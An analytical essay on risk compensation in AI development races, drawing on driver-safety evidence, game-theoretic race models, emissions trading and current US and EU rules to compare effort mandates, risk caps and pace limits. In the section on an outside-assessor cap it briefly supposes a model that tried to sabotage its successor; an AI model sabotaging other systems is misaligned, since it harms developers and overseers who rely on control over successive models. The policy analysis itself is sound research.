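Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a single rule that made drivers wear a head and neck restraint. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but there were more accidents per race. As in Peltzman's account, some people without the new protection, in this case spectators and pit crews, faced more danger. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* (2006) describes a similar pattern in the five years after the driver Dale Earnhardt died at Daytona in 2001. NASCAR introduced cushioned walls and safer seats, and accidents became more common, but injuries fell over some 3,000 crashes. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and Earnhardt's death may itself have changed how people drove.

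Formula One is the clearest case of a full offset among professional drivers. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, and concludes that drivers became more reckless as the cars became safer.

The evidence overall supports a partial offset whose size depends on the setting. The offset is small or undetectable for seat-belt laws, clear but modest in NASCAR, and possibly complete in early Formula One. Later evidence gives little support to Peltzman's claim of a nearly complete offset on ordinary roads. Some studies found that belts or belt laws were associated with more deaths, but Cohen and Einav think several of them erred by ignoring why people choose to wear belts.

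Applying these numbers to AI is risky for two reasons. Carmakers had to install the devices and drivers responded to them, but an AI company would both do the required safety work and decide how far to push capability. Drivers can also shift danger onto pedestrians, while an AI disaster would harm the developer too. Peltzman's general point about regulation still applies to both cases. He said that a rule can forbid what people would otherwise do, but it "doesn't take the basic incentive away."

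### An AI race with a required safety share

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models that incentive with three competing AI companies, or labs, each with its own systems and growing supply of compute. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At first, each lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. At that pace, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of disaster.

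The danger comes partly from having a system of a given capability in use and partly from training a more capable one. Safety knowledge reduces both:

hazard = (danger of use + danger of advancing) × exp(−K)

The hazard is the monthly rate at which a disaster occurs, and K is the knowledge a lab has accumulated. With 5% of its compute on safety, a lab gains about 1.03 units of knowledge a year. A year's gain cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Half of the learning at the 5% share would happen without any dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share, so a lab that raises its share from 5% to 25% learns only about 1.6 times as fast.

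A disaster at any lab wipes out what all three labs stand to gain. If no disaster happens, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value, and arriving early improves a lab's chances of winning it. A lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are tied.

Now suppose one lab considers arriving a month later. The delay costs it 0.25% through discounting, because it values later rewards less, and another 2.5% through its lower chance of winning the prize. In return, the lab gets more time to learn about safety. Let V be the amount by which a month's delay at all three labs would reduce the industry's cumulative hazard. One lab's delay affects only its own systems, a third of the total, so it reduces the hazard by V/3. The lab will wait only if

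V/3 ≥ 0.25% + 2.5%, or V ≥ 8.25%.

If a single authority chose the pace for all three, it would count all of V and could ignore the prize, because some lab will win it whatever the pace. Its threshold would be 0.25%.

Extra safety knowledge can make the labs race faster because it lowers V. When there is less danger ahead, another month of learning removes less of it. At the old pace, V drops below 8.25%, so waiting is no longer worthwhile and each lab moves compute into capability research.

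Gan tests this with two sets of runs. In one, a rule raises every lab's safety share. In the other, the share stays at 5% but safety research becomes more productive, so the same level of safety takes less effort. The table shows risk before and after the labs respond. The 65% and 46% in the third column come from solving his equations with research held at 50%, and the other figures are his.

| Change at every lab | Research share after labs respond | Risk if research stays at 50% | Risk after labs respond |
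|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Safety share raised to 10% | 59% | 65% | 67.5% |
| Safety share raised to 25% | 75% (maximum) | 46% | 53.6% |
| Safety research 1.25 times as productive | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| Safety research 1.5 times as productive | 78% | 51% | 59% |
| Safety research twice as productive | 95% (maximum) | 32% | 44% |

In every row, labs offset only part of the safety gain. They offset about a quarter of the gain from a higher required safety share, and 26% to 34% of the gain from more productive safety research. Both changes still leave everyone considerably safer.

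Compensation is milder here than in Trammell's one-developer model, partly because the labs have less room to speed up. Doubling the compute spent on capability research raises its pace by only about 40%, so increasing capability research's share of compute from 50% to 75% shortens the race from 18 months to about 16. The labs also have no more compute to move, because under the 25% safety requirement they put the other 75% into capability research and leave nothing for customers. They would spend more on capability research if they could, so the requirement has started to limit pace as well as mandate safety effort.

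The labs in the model readily shift compute away from serving customers because serving them earns nothing. A real company needs the revenue, so it would probably keep some of that compute for customers. This could make the true offset smaller than Gan's.

His results also include a case where better safety research slows the labs down. When safety research is only three quarters as productive as in the main scenario, labs put 95% of their compute into capability research and the risk is 89%. They have little reason to wait, since they would learn little and be exposed to dangerous systems for longer. If safety research then improved to the level of the main scenario, they would cut capability research to 50% of their compute, and risk would fall by 14 percentage points. If that share were fixed at 50% throughout, the same improvement would lower risk by only about 11 points. So whether labs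 compensate for an advance depends on the initial productivity of safety research, which is unknown.

The main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, as in Gan's other model, and none of these percentages is a forecast. Gan set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to put half their compute into research. No strength produces that choice if the initial risk is below about 12% or the race would take less than about 13 months. All the runs in the table start from the 75% scenario. They show that an effort mandate can still lower risk even if faster racing cancels part of its benefit, but they can't show how large that loss would be for real companies.

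### What the American rules fix

The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promise safety effort. The companies' internal controls are supposed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord gained deadlines in December 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters) reports that the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines determine when the work has to begin, but do not limit how much risk a company may take or how fast it may move. The accord is still voluntary, and its signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

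Three states have passed laws that require some safety work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

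These duties all count as effort mandates, since none of them itself sets a maximum risk, a minimum level of safety achieved or a limit on pace. A framework might name a level of danger at which the company will stop, much like a risk cap. But if the company chooses the level, it can choose a lenient one, or relax a strict one when it starts to hold the company back.

The duty to report incidents could give regulators information they now lack, though it has the same weakness as police accident reports. Regulators would learn about the failures that happened, but not how much extra capability a company had built because its safeguards had improved, so incident counts could fall while the risk of a rare disaster rose.

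### What audits could change

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race. In his model, a lab's willingness to wait depends on the number of labs, the discount rate and the prize for arriving early, and an audit changes none of these. If audits lead labs to do more or better safety research, risk falls by roughly the partial amounts in the table. With the 25% safety share, racing labs still face a 53.6% risk, compared with 4.1% if a common rule also set their pace. The same argument applies to the state laws to the extent that they require similar work.

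Audits might also work in ways that Gan's model leaves out. Gan acknowledges that he does not measure monitoring or oversight, so his model cannot show how well they work. The labs in his model also know exactly how dangerous their systems are, while real companies do not. With k = 0, an auditor who corrected the overconfident developer in Trammell's *notes on risk compensation* would lead it to halve its capability, and the true risk would fall from 86% to 63% without any new safety research. Gan's argument misses this benefit of better information because it considers only companies' incentives.

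But an audit may also lead a cautious company to move faster, by showing that its system is safer than it had feared. Audits do the most good where companies underestimate the danger, and are most likely to cause compensation where companies overestimate it. A company that is winning a race has reasons to believe its systems are safe, so my guess is that underestimating the danger is the more likely error.

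An audit could also stop a dangerous release if the people who received the findings had the power and the will to act on them. Under the accord, the findings go to an independent committee of the company's own board. The accord does not require the company to publish them, so if the committee let a release go ahead despite a bad report, the public and the company's rivals might never learn of the report.

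## Safety floors and risk caps among competing developers

Safety floors and risk caps limit the outcome, which an effort mandate does not. For a single developer, a binding fixed cap holds risk at the limit. Among competitors, such a rule also changes what each developer expects its rivals to do.

### The argument for a common floor

A developer in a race can gain on its rivals by cutting safety. The rivals must then cut safety too or accept a smaller chance of winning. Once all of them have cut safety, everyone faces more risk and no developer is more likely to win than before. A common safety floor stops these cuts at a level the regulator chooses. No developer can gain by going below it, and none has to worry that a rival will. If the floor is a minimum probability of avoiding disaster, it also caps the risk of disaster.

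Safety floors and risk caps can fail in several ways. A developer may be careless because it underestimates the danger, whatever its rivals are doing, and it would resist a safety floor instead of welcoming it as protection. A floor also gives an advantage to any serious competitor it leaves out, and it doesn't protect anyone if developers secretly ignore it. Capping each developer's risk limits the total risk only in special cases.

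Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that risk stays below some level. It doesn't show whether cheaper safety lowers risk further, and the answer varies by model.

### A race with a minimum level of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which it does with probability 1 − s. Otherwise it succeeds. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

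In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more to it than losing, so it gains εes/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

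es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

Let μ be the maximum capability a team can have, e the enmity between teams and n the number of teams. If μ/(en) is above 1, every team chooses complete safety. With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 20% and the risk of disaster is 80%. When μ/(en) is below 1, adding teams or enmity raises the risk of disaster.

A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins. It chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, because with any more safety the runner-up could overtake it by lowering its own safety. The average risk in the five-team example is then 83%.

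Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a safety floor, but it is easy to add a minimum safety level f to their model. Whoever wins has a safety level of at least f, so the risk is at most 1 − f for any number of teams, any enmity and any state of knowledge. If capabilities are unknown and f is above μ/(en), every team would like less safety than the floor allows, so they all choose exactly f and the risk is exactly 1 − f.

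A safety floor also benefits the teams. Under the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, each of the five teams has an expected payoff of 0.04 without a floor and 0.18 with a floor of 90%. Each team still wins one time in five, but the floor makes the winner's AI much less likely to cause a disaster. However, a team would do even better if it alone were exempt. It would cut its safety to about 55%, win about 55% of the time and have an expected payoff of 0.30.

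When capabilities are public, a safety floor f can reduce risk by more than it requires. The runner-up cannot go below f, so a leader with a lead of Δ can choose a safety level of f + Δ and still win. With a lead of 0.2, e = 1 and no floor, the runner-up takes no precautions, and the leader can choose a safety level of at most 20% and still win. A 50% floor raises the leader's safety to 70%. Even a 10% floor, which the leader already exceeds, raises its safety to 30%, because it no longer has to stay ahead of a team that takes no precautions.

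If a new technique halves the speed that a team gives up for each unit of safety, the effect in the model is the same as doubling μ. The table gives the average risk for five teams with e = 1.

| Floor | Capabilities unknown | Unknown, safety at half the cost | Capabilities public | Public, safety at half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 83% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 34% | 23% |
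| 90% | 10% | 10% | 2% | 1% |

With no floor and unknown capabilities, the technique raises every team's safety from 20% to 40%. Each team gives up exactly as much speed as before, so there is no risk compensation. Under a binding floor, the teams keep their safety where it is and take the whole gain as speed. The technique then adds no safety, though every team is still far safer than it would be without the floor.

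With public capabilities, making safety easier to achieve lowers risk even under a binding floor, because the winner can turn the same lead into twice as much extra safety. This result depends on an assumption that favours the floor, namely that teams care about capability only as a way to win, so a leader whose victory is secure uses the rest of its lead for safety. The developer in Trammell's model always wants more capability and would use the lead to get it. Real companies earn more from a better product even when they are ahead, so I expect many of them to behave more like Trammell's developer.

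Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. The floor also reverses this result if it binds in that case. Making capabilities public then lowers the risk, because a leader that knows it is ahead can exceed the floor and still stay ahead.

### A cap on each deployment

Teams in that race never take more risk when safety becomes easier to achieve, but the states in Stafford and colleagues' two-state race do, which makes it a harder test of a risk cap. The paper does not study a cap, so this report derives the effects of one that forbids any deployment with more than a 10% risk of disaster. The derivation uses the values in the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.3.

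Partial deployment, with its 5% risk, is always legal. Full deployment becomes legal only when its risk falls to 10%.

| Risk of each full deployment | Overall risk without a cap | Overall risk with a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 4% |
| 16% | 17% | 4% |
| 11% | 12% | 4% |
| 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

While full deployment is over the cap, neither state can use it, so both stay as cautious as they would be without a cap when its risk is above 20%. Reducing its risk from 22% to 16% therefore has no effect, whereas without the cap it would more than quadruple the overall risk. The cap also makes both states better off. When full deployment carries a 16% risk, the cap raises the leader's expected payoff from −0.18 to −0.10 and the laggard's from −0.41 to −0.27, on a scale where winning is worth 0 and disaster −1.

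Once the risk of full deployment falls below 10%, both states deploy fully and the overall risk jumps from about 4% to almost 11%, so a safety improvement has again made disaster more likely. The cap delays this response and makes it smaller. Without a cap, the overall risk peaks at about 18%.

The cap also limits the overall risk, though to a higher level than the cap itself. Even the least reliable version ends the race half the time, through victory or disaster, so the states make at most two attempts between them on average. With each attempt capped at a 10% risk, the overall risk is at most 20%. In equilibrium, the overall risk is only 1.07 times that of a single full deployment, because the leader's first attempt nearly always ends the race.

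The same cap reduces risk less when the rivals are more hostile. If enmity is 0.6, the leader deploys its partial version immediately, and the overall risk is about 8% even while full deployment is illegal. A cap below 5% would forbid every deployment before mastery and bring the risk to zero, but only because Stafford and colleagues assume in their main model that mastery removes all danger. A regulator could also keep lowering the cap so that it stayed between the risks of partial and full deployment. In the low-enmity example, this would hold the overall risk at about 4% until the two kinds of deployment were almost equally safe.

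Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, replace these few capability levels with a continuous choice of speed. In their two-firm race, there is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below a rising safety threshold, and the danger never falls as that firm moves further above it. Some levels of danger ensure racing and others rule it out. In the range between them, racing and restraint are both equilibria. Under restraint, a leader that gets too far ahead of safety stops and waits.

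Safety progress can therefore favour restraint, by making the threshold rise faster, or racing, by making it less dangerous to exceed the threshold. A rule that kept both firms at or below the threshold, in effect a risk cap of zero, would remove this conflict. The firms could then advance faster at no risk if the threshold rose faster, and the danger above it would no longer influence them. In the middle range, such a rule might need little enforcement, since restraint is already an equilibrium if each firm expects it of the other.

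### Each developer's risk and the total

Because a limit on each developer's risk does not fix the total, a regulator has to work backwards from the total it will accept. Three developers with independent risks of 10% carry a total risk of

1 − 0.9³ = 27%.

If three developers each pose an independent risk of disaster, a regulator would have to limit each one's risk to 1 − 0.9^(1/3), or about 3.5%, to keep the total at 10%. Risk accumulates over repeated releases in the same way. A company that makes twelve releases in a year, each with an independent 1% risk, has an 11% chance of causing a disaster.

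Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because AI companies use similar methods and could share the same blind spots. Three developers that each have a 10% risk of disaster carry a total risk of 10% if one hidden flaw would cause all three disasters or none, and 30% if no two disasters could coincide. A regulator that doesn't know how the risks are related can still guarantee a total of at most 10% by limiting each developer to 3.3%.

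In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, capping each team's risk also caps the total risk, because the race ends when the first team builds an AI and the losers never deploy theirs. This assumption would be reasonable if one developer's success gave it the power to stop all the others. But several companies now sell advanced systems at the same time, and each can cause harm, so the total risk matters more than any one company's share.

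A limit on total risk has to be divided among companies. Equal shares would shrink whenever a new company entered, and they would ignore differences in what it costs each company to reduce risk. Governments that limit pollution often let companies trade their shares instead. Europe's largest scheme of this kind has also shown what happens when someone makes an extra effort to cut pollution under a fixed total.

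### The waterbed effect

The EU Emissions Trading System sets an overall limit on greenhouse gas emissions from electricity generation and industry. A company needs one allowance for each tonne it emits, and it can sell allowances it doesn't need or save them for later. If Germany closes a coal plant, other companies can use the allowances the plant would have needed. This is called the "waterbed effect", because pressing down on a waterbed in one place makes it rise in another. Clean Energy Wire's *National climate measures and European emission trading* reports that Germany, the Netherlands and the UK regularly faced the criticism that cutting emissions on their own would have this effect.

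Perino (2020) puts the effect at 100% under the fixed cap that applied before a 2018 reform, so national policies that overlapped with the system brought no direct climate benefit. A binding risk cap works the same way. A safety advance is like extra abatement, and the room it creates for more capability is like the allowances that abatement frees. The effect also meant that a cold winter or an economic boom could not raise total emissions above the cap.

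The campaign group Sandbag (2016) disputed that this described the real market. It calculated that there were so many unused allowances that, in the short term, companies would use only 2% to 8% of those freed by extra action, and more than 90% would join the surplus. This is a good objection to the claim that emissions bounce back at once, but a saved allowance still permits a tonne of emissions later. For extra action to lower the total over time, someone has to cancel the allowances it frees.

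The EU did this through its Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. When more than 833 million allowances are in circulation, the reserve withholds some from auction. The original design would eventually have returned all of them to the market, but a 2018 reform limited how many the reserve could hold (Perino, 2019). From 2023, it could hold only as many allowances as governments had auctioned in the previous year, and the EU would permanently cancel the rest. Because the reserve would start with more than a billion allowances, any further allowance that entered it would lead to a cancellation. Extra abatement could now lower the cap by adding to the surplus, though Perino described this effect as partial and temporary.

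According to Carbon Market Watch's *Shooting blanks*, the reserve has led to the cancellation of more than 3.4 billion allowances. Some of these came from a surplus that had built up over many years rather than from extra national effort.

An automatic adjustment can go wrong if it responds to the wrong signal. The University of Hamburg (2021) warned that the EU's allowance reserve uses a distorted indicator of market conditions and could make extra national emissions cuts backfire. If a government announces that it will close its coal plants in ten years, companies expect allowances to be cheaper by then, so they save fewer now. The surplus shrinks, the EU cancels fewer allowances, and total emissions can end up higher than if the government had done nothing.

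A later government can also undo the adjustment. In *Getting the balance right*, Cludius and Graichen (2026) report that the European Commission has proposed to end the cancellations. CE Delft's *Revision of the EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* (2026) calculates that the reserve would then last until 2042 instead of 2038, because allowances that the EU would have cancelled could still return to the market.

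For AI, a similar mechanism would lower the risk cap as safety became cheaper, so that part of each advance reduced risk. The choice of signal would matter just as much. If regulators tightened the cap whenever companies stayed well below it, companies would have a reason to use their full allowance. It would be better to tie the cap to a measure of progress in safety techniques that no single company could influence much. AI risk would be harder to regulate than emissions in one respect, because officials can measure emissions in tonnes but have no comparable way to measure the risk of disaster.

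### Limits that companies set for themselves

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains something close to a risk cap. The Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, as the Georgetown research centre CSET explains, and its safety and security chapter covers only models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the fourth commitment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a company that signs must specify criteria for the systemic risks it will accept, determine whether its model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model.

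The company writes its own criteria, so this is not yet a common floor. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team free to choose its own minimum could choose μ/(en), the level of safety it would have picked anyway, and nothing would change. Self-imposed criteria can still help, because they force a company to decide in advance what it would refuse to release, and relaxing them later may be embarrassing. But a company that expects its rivals to set lenient criteria has an incentive to set lenient ones too, the same incentive it had to cut safety in the first place.

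Outside pressure could bring the criteria closer together. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on these models from August 2, 2026, by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it. If the Commission used those powers against companies with weak criteria, it would in effect set a minimum for everyone.

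Another part of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) does adjust to new safety techniques. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, so they may have to adopt a better safety method when it becomes standard. This stops a company from relying on outdated precautions, but it is still an effort mandate and does not limit capability.

### A cap set by outside assessors

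The AI Futures Project proposes that the government, rather than the companies, set a cap on the existential risk from each company's operations. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to each company as its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the risk over a set future period. The weighted average of the assessors' estimates, with the same weights for every company, would have to stay within the cap.

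The proposal's example is the 18-month period on which Gan based his models, with a 75% risk of disaster at full speed. The group judges that the cap could reduce that risk to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

The group converts the 40% into an average of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. These figures agree if the period still lasts 18 months, because three companies then operate for a combined 54 months, and an independent 1% risk in each of those months gives a total of 42%. But a cap that works by slowing companies down would lengthen the period. Over 30 months, a monthly average of 1% would give a total of 60%, and the average would have to fall to about 0.57% to keep the total at 40%. A fourth company would also raise the total. The legal limit would need to be stated for all companies together, or adjusted as companies entered and the schedule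 slipped.

Unlike limits on computing power, a cap of this kind rewards any method of lowering risk. The AI Futures Project gives the example of companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. A company could also be allowed to advance further if it monitored its systems more closely or withdrew a model that had tried to sabotage its successor. Companies that now see safety research as a cost would have a commercial reason to fund it, because it would allow them to build more capable systems. The group doubts that the cap would encourage long-term safety research, because assessors would look only at near-term risk.

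The effect of a safety advance would depend on how the government updated the cap. The proposal would set the cap at the level of risk that the United States could achieve alone. Each safety advance lowers that level, so a government that followed the principle would tighten the cap each time. If it left the cap at 1%, companies would use the advance to go faster, as in the waterbed effect.

The group also suggests relaxing the limit if China accelerates, which would bring back some of the competitive pressure that a common floor should remove. Gan shows how a fixed limit could conflict with the need to stay ahead. In his scenario, the most capable system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if nobody had learned anything about safety. Learning enough to close that gap would take at least 17 months with every chip devoted to safety research. If safety research were less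 than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy could respect the cap and keep the delay within a year. The government would then have to choose between letting its companies exceed the limit and letting a rival catch up.

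## Binding limits on the pace of development

Under a fixed risk cap, developers can use every later safety gain to build more capable systems until a regulator tightens the cap. A pace limit prevents this by restricting how fast they develop and how powerful their systems can be, so safety advances lower risk instead.

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a race among three labs. When safety research becomes twice as productive, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 95% of their compute and lose part of the benefit. The table shows what happens if a rule caps the share of compute used for capability research.

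| Maximum research share | Risk at first | Risk if safety research becomes twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 44% |
| 50% | 75% | 32% |
| 7.7% | 47% | 9% |

The 9% comes from solving Gan's equations with research held at 7.7%. The 50% limit would change nothing at first, because the labs already choose 50%. It would bind only once safety improved, when it would preserve 12 percentage points of risk reduction that faster racing would have cancelled. The 7.7% limit makes the race a year longer and lowers risk immediately. It also makes the later safety advance more valuable, because the labs have more time to learn before they reach the most dangerous systems.

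A limit on research may not prevent all risk compensation. A lab limited to using 7.7% of its compute for research has far more left to serve customers. Gan assumes that serving more customers adds no danger, but if it does, some compensation could return through wider deployment. A lab could also cut its own safety work as outside research improved. Gan rules this out by holding safety at 5% of compute, but an effort mandate alongside the pace limit would prevent such cuts.

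### Why a racing lab will not wait

The earlier calculation put the racing labs' threshold for accepting another month of delay at 8.25% and a single authority's at 0.25%. The general formula shows where the difference comes from. It uses five quantities:

- V is the value of a month, the amount by which a month's delay at every lab would cut the industry's cumulative hazard. Cumulative hazard is the monthly disaster rate added up over the whole race, and a 75% risk corresponds to a total of 1.39. A V of 1% means that the month removes 0.01 from this total.
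- N is the number of labs, here 3.
- r is the discount rate, the proportion by which a lab values a reward less for each month it has to wait. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
- κ measures how much the commercial prize depends on arriving early. Gan's value of 0.075 means that each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%.
- π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, here one half.

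Suppose one lab considers waiting a month while its rivals carry on. Its systems account for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so its delay removes V/N.

The delay costs the lab r through discounting. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize. When all the labs are level, each wins with probability 1/N, and a month's delay reduces that probability by

κ · (1/N) · (1 − 1/N) = κ(N − 1)/N²,

which is about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth Nπ times everything the lab can expect to gain from the race, or 1.5 times in this case. Multiplying the two gives a loss of κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.5% of the lab's expected gain.

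The lab accepts the month if the benefit is at least as large as the cost:

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%,

which Gan rounds to 8.3%. Under a common rule, all of V counts and discounting is the only cost, so the month is worthwhile if V ≥ r, or 0.25%. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as the labs would demand if they decided together.

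Most of the gap comes from competition for the prize. If the prize didn't depend on speed, each lab would need only Nr, or 0.75%, and would cut its research share to 0.33%. The race would last 55 months and carry a 12% risk. Competition does so much damage partly because each lab ignores two thirds of the danger it creates. If labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, the risk would be 33%.

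More labs make waiting harder. Going from two labs to four raises the threshold from 5% to 10.6% and the risk from 53% to 81%. In this comparison, each new lab brings its own compute, and the industry's total hazard at any common pace stays the same.

The 8.3% follows from Gan's choice of κ, so it is not a measurement of real companies' incentives. If κ were half as large, the labs would put only 8% into research and the risk would be 49%.

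### Racing, restraint and a common rule

Gan's common rule sets the research share that is best for the labs as a group. The table compares it with racing and with restraint by a single lab. The 20 months in the second row come from his formula for arrival dates.

| Who holds back | Research share | Length of race | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 69 months for that lab, about 20 for its rivals | 57% |
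| All labs, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All labs, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even a research share of 0.06% allows research to continue, because compute in the model doubles every six months. After 69 months, each lab has almost 3,000 times the compute it started with, and 0.06% of that is more than its entire original supply.

A lab that adopts this share alone achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would bring. Its rivals slow down a little because, with one competitor far behind, each already has a nearly even chance of winning the prize and gains slightly less from another month's lead, but they still finish the race in less than two years. A milder limit of 5% or 10% research, adopted by one lab, also achieves less than a third of what it would if it bound every lab.

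The 47% figure is probably the most relevant for policy, since few governments would accept a delay of more than four years. The benefit of a year's delay is modest because safety research stays at 5% of compute. How labs use a delay matters as much as its length. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an early 12-month pause that moved compute from capability research to safety cut the risk from 75% to 20%.

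All these results assume the AI Futures Project's judgment that racing carries a 75% risk. Gan also tries 25%, adjusting the strength of the contest so that labs still choose 50% research. A racing lab then waits a month if doing so removes at least 1.7% of the hazard, about seven times the threshold under a common rule. The common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69, though the proportional reduction is still large.

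Gan describes one way to remove the pressure to race without limiting pace. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Each lab's research would bring the whole industry closer to dangerous systems, so each lab would take all of that danger into account. In the model, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, though, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals could also use what they publish.

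### When firms might hold back by themselves

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. In his model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole race, so none can react when another breaks the pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two self-interested firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, and they can sometimes hold back without a mandate.

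Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The safety threshold rises at speed g, which is less than 1. The race is safe while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. In the simplest version, disaster occurs at a constant rate λ while any system is above the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α per unit of its own speed and shrinks at rate β per unit of its rival's. Since α exceeds β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

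Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at rate α − β and they face the danger λ. With a discount rate r, a stream of profit that starts at 1 is then worth

R = 1/[r + λ − (α − β)].

If both pace themselves, they rise with the threshold at speed g. Their profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but they face no danger, so the stream is worth

P = 1/[r − g(α − β)].

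Pacing is at least as good as racing when P ≥ R, which means that the bottom of the first fraction must be at least as large as the bottom of the second:

r + λ − (α − β) ≥ r − g(α − β).

Cancelling r and rearranging gives

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If the danger is smaller than that, each firm can do better by racing, whatever its rival does, and joint pacing breaks down.

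For example, let α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and r = 0.25 a year, and let the disaster rate above the threshold be 5% a year. Racing is then worth 10 years of current profit. If safety advances half as fast as the firms can advance, so that g = 0.5, pacing is worth only 6.7 years and the firms race. If g rises to 0.8, pacing is worth 11.1 years. The disaster rate needed to make pacing worthwhile falls from 10% to 4%, so the assumed 5% is now high enough.

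However, a firm that slows down alone gives up more than it would if both slowed, because its growth falls by (1 − g)α and it gets no offsetting benefit from a slower rival. Against a rival that always races, even a leader that could keep the industry safe for a while by waiting at the threshold will prefer to race unless the disaster rate λ exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 10% when g is 0.8. At a disaster rate between 4% and 10%, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

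Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader that waits at the threshold while its rival catches up. The leader does better by waiting if the rival would then pace too. But if the rival will race regardless, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 from waiting first and 0.3448 from racing at once.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes a similar picture of rival states racing to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans. In the usual version, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and the other side gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing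 exposes even the winner to catastrophic risks. Racing may make sense against an opponent certain to race, they argue, but a state can influence whether its opponent does. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range fits this argument better than it fits a prisoner's dilemma. A binding limit in that range would give each firm a reason to trust the other without requiring either to act against its interests.

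Below the lower threshold, a mandate would have to overcome both firms' preference for racing. It might still be justified, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits and so could keep racing at a disaster rate far too high for everyone else. A mandate might also be necessary if the firms had already moved far above the safety threshold. A pause would then mean a long wait in a dangerous position, and the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model prefers to keep racing.

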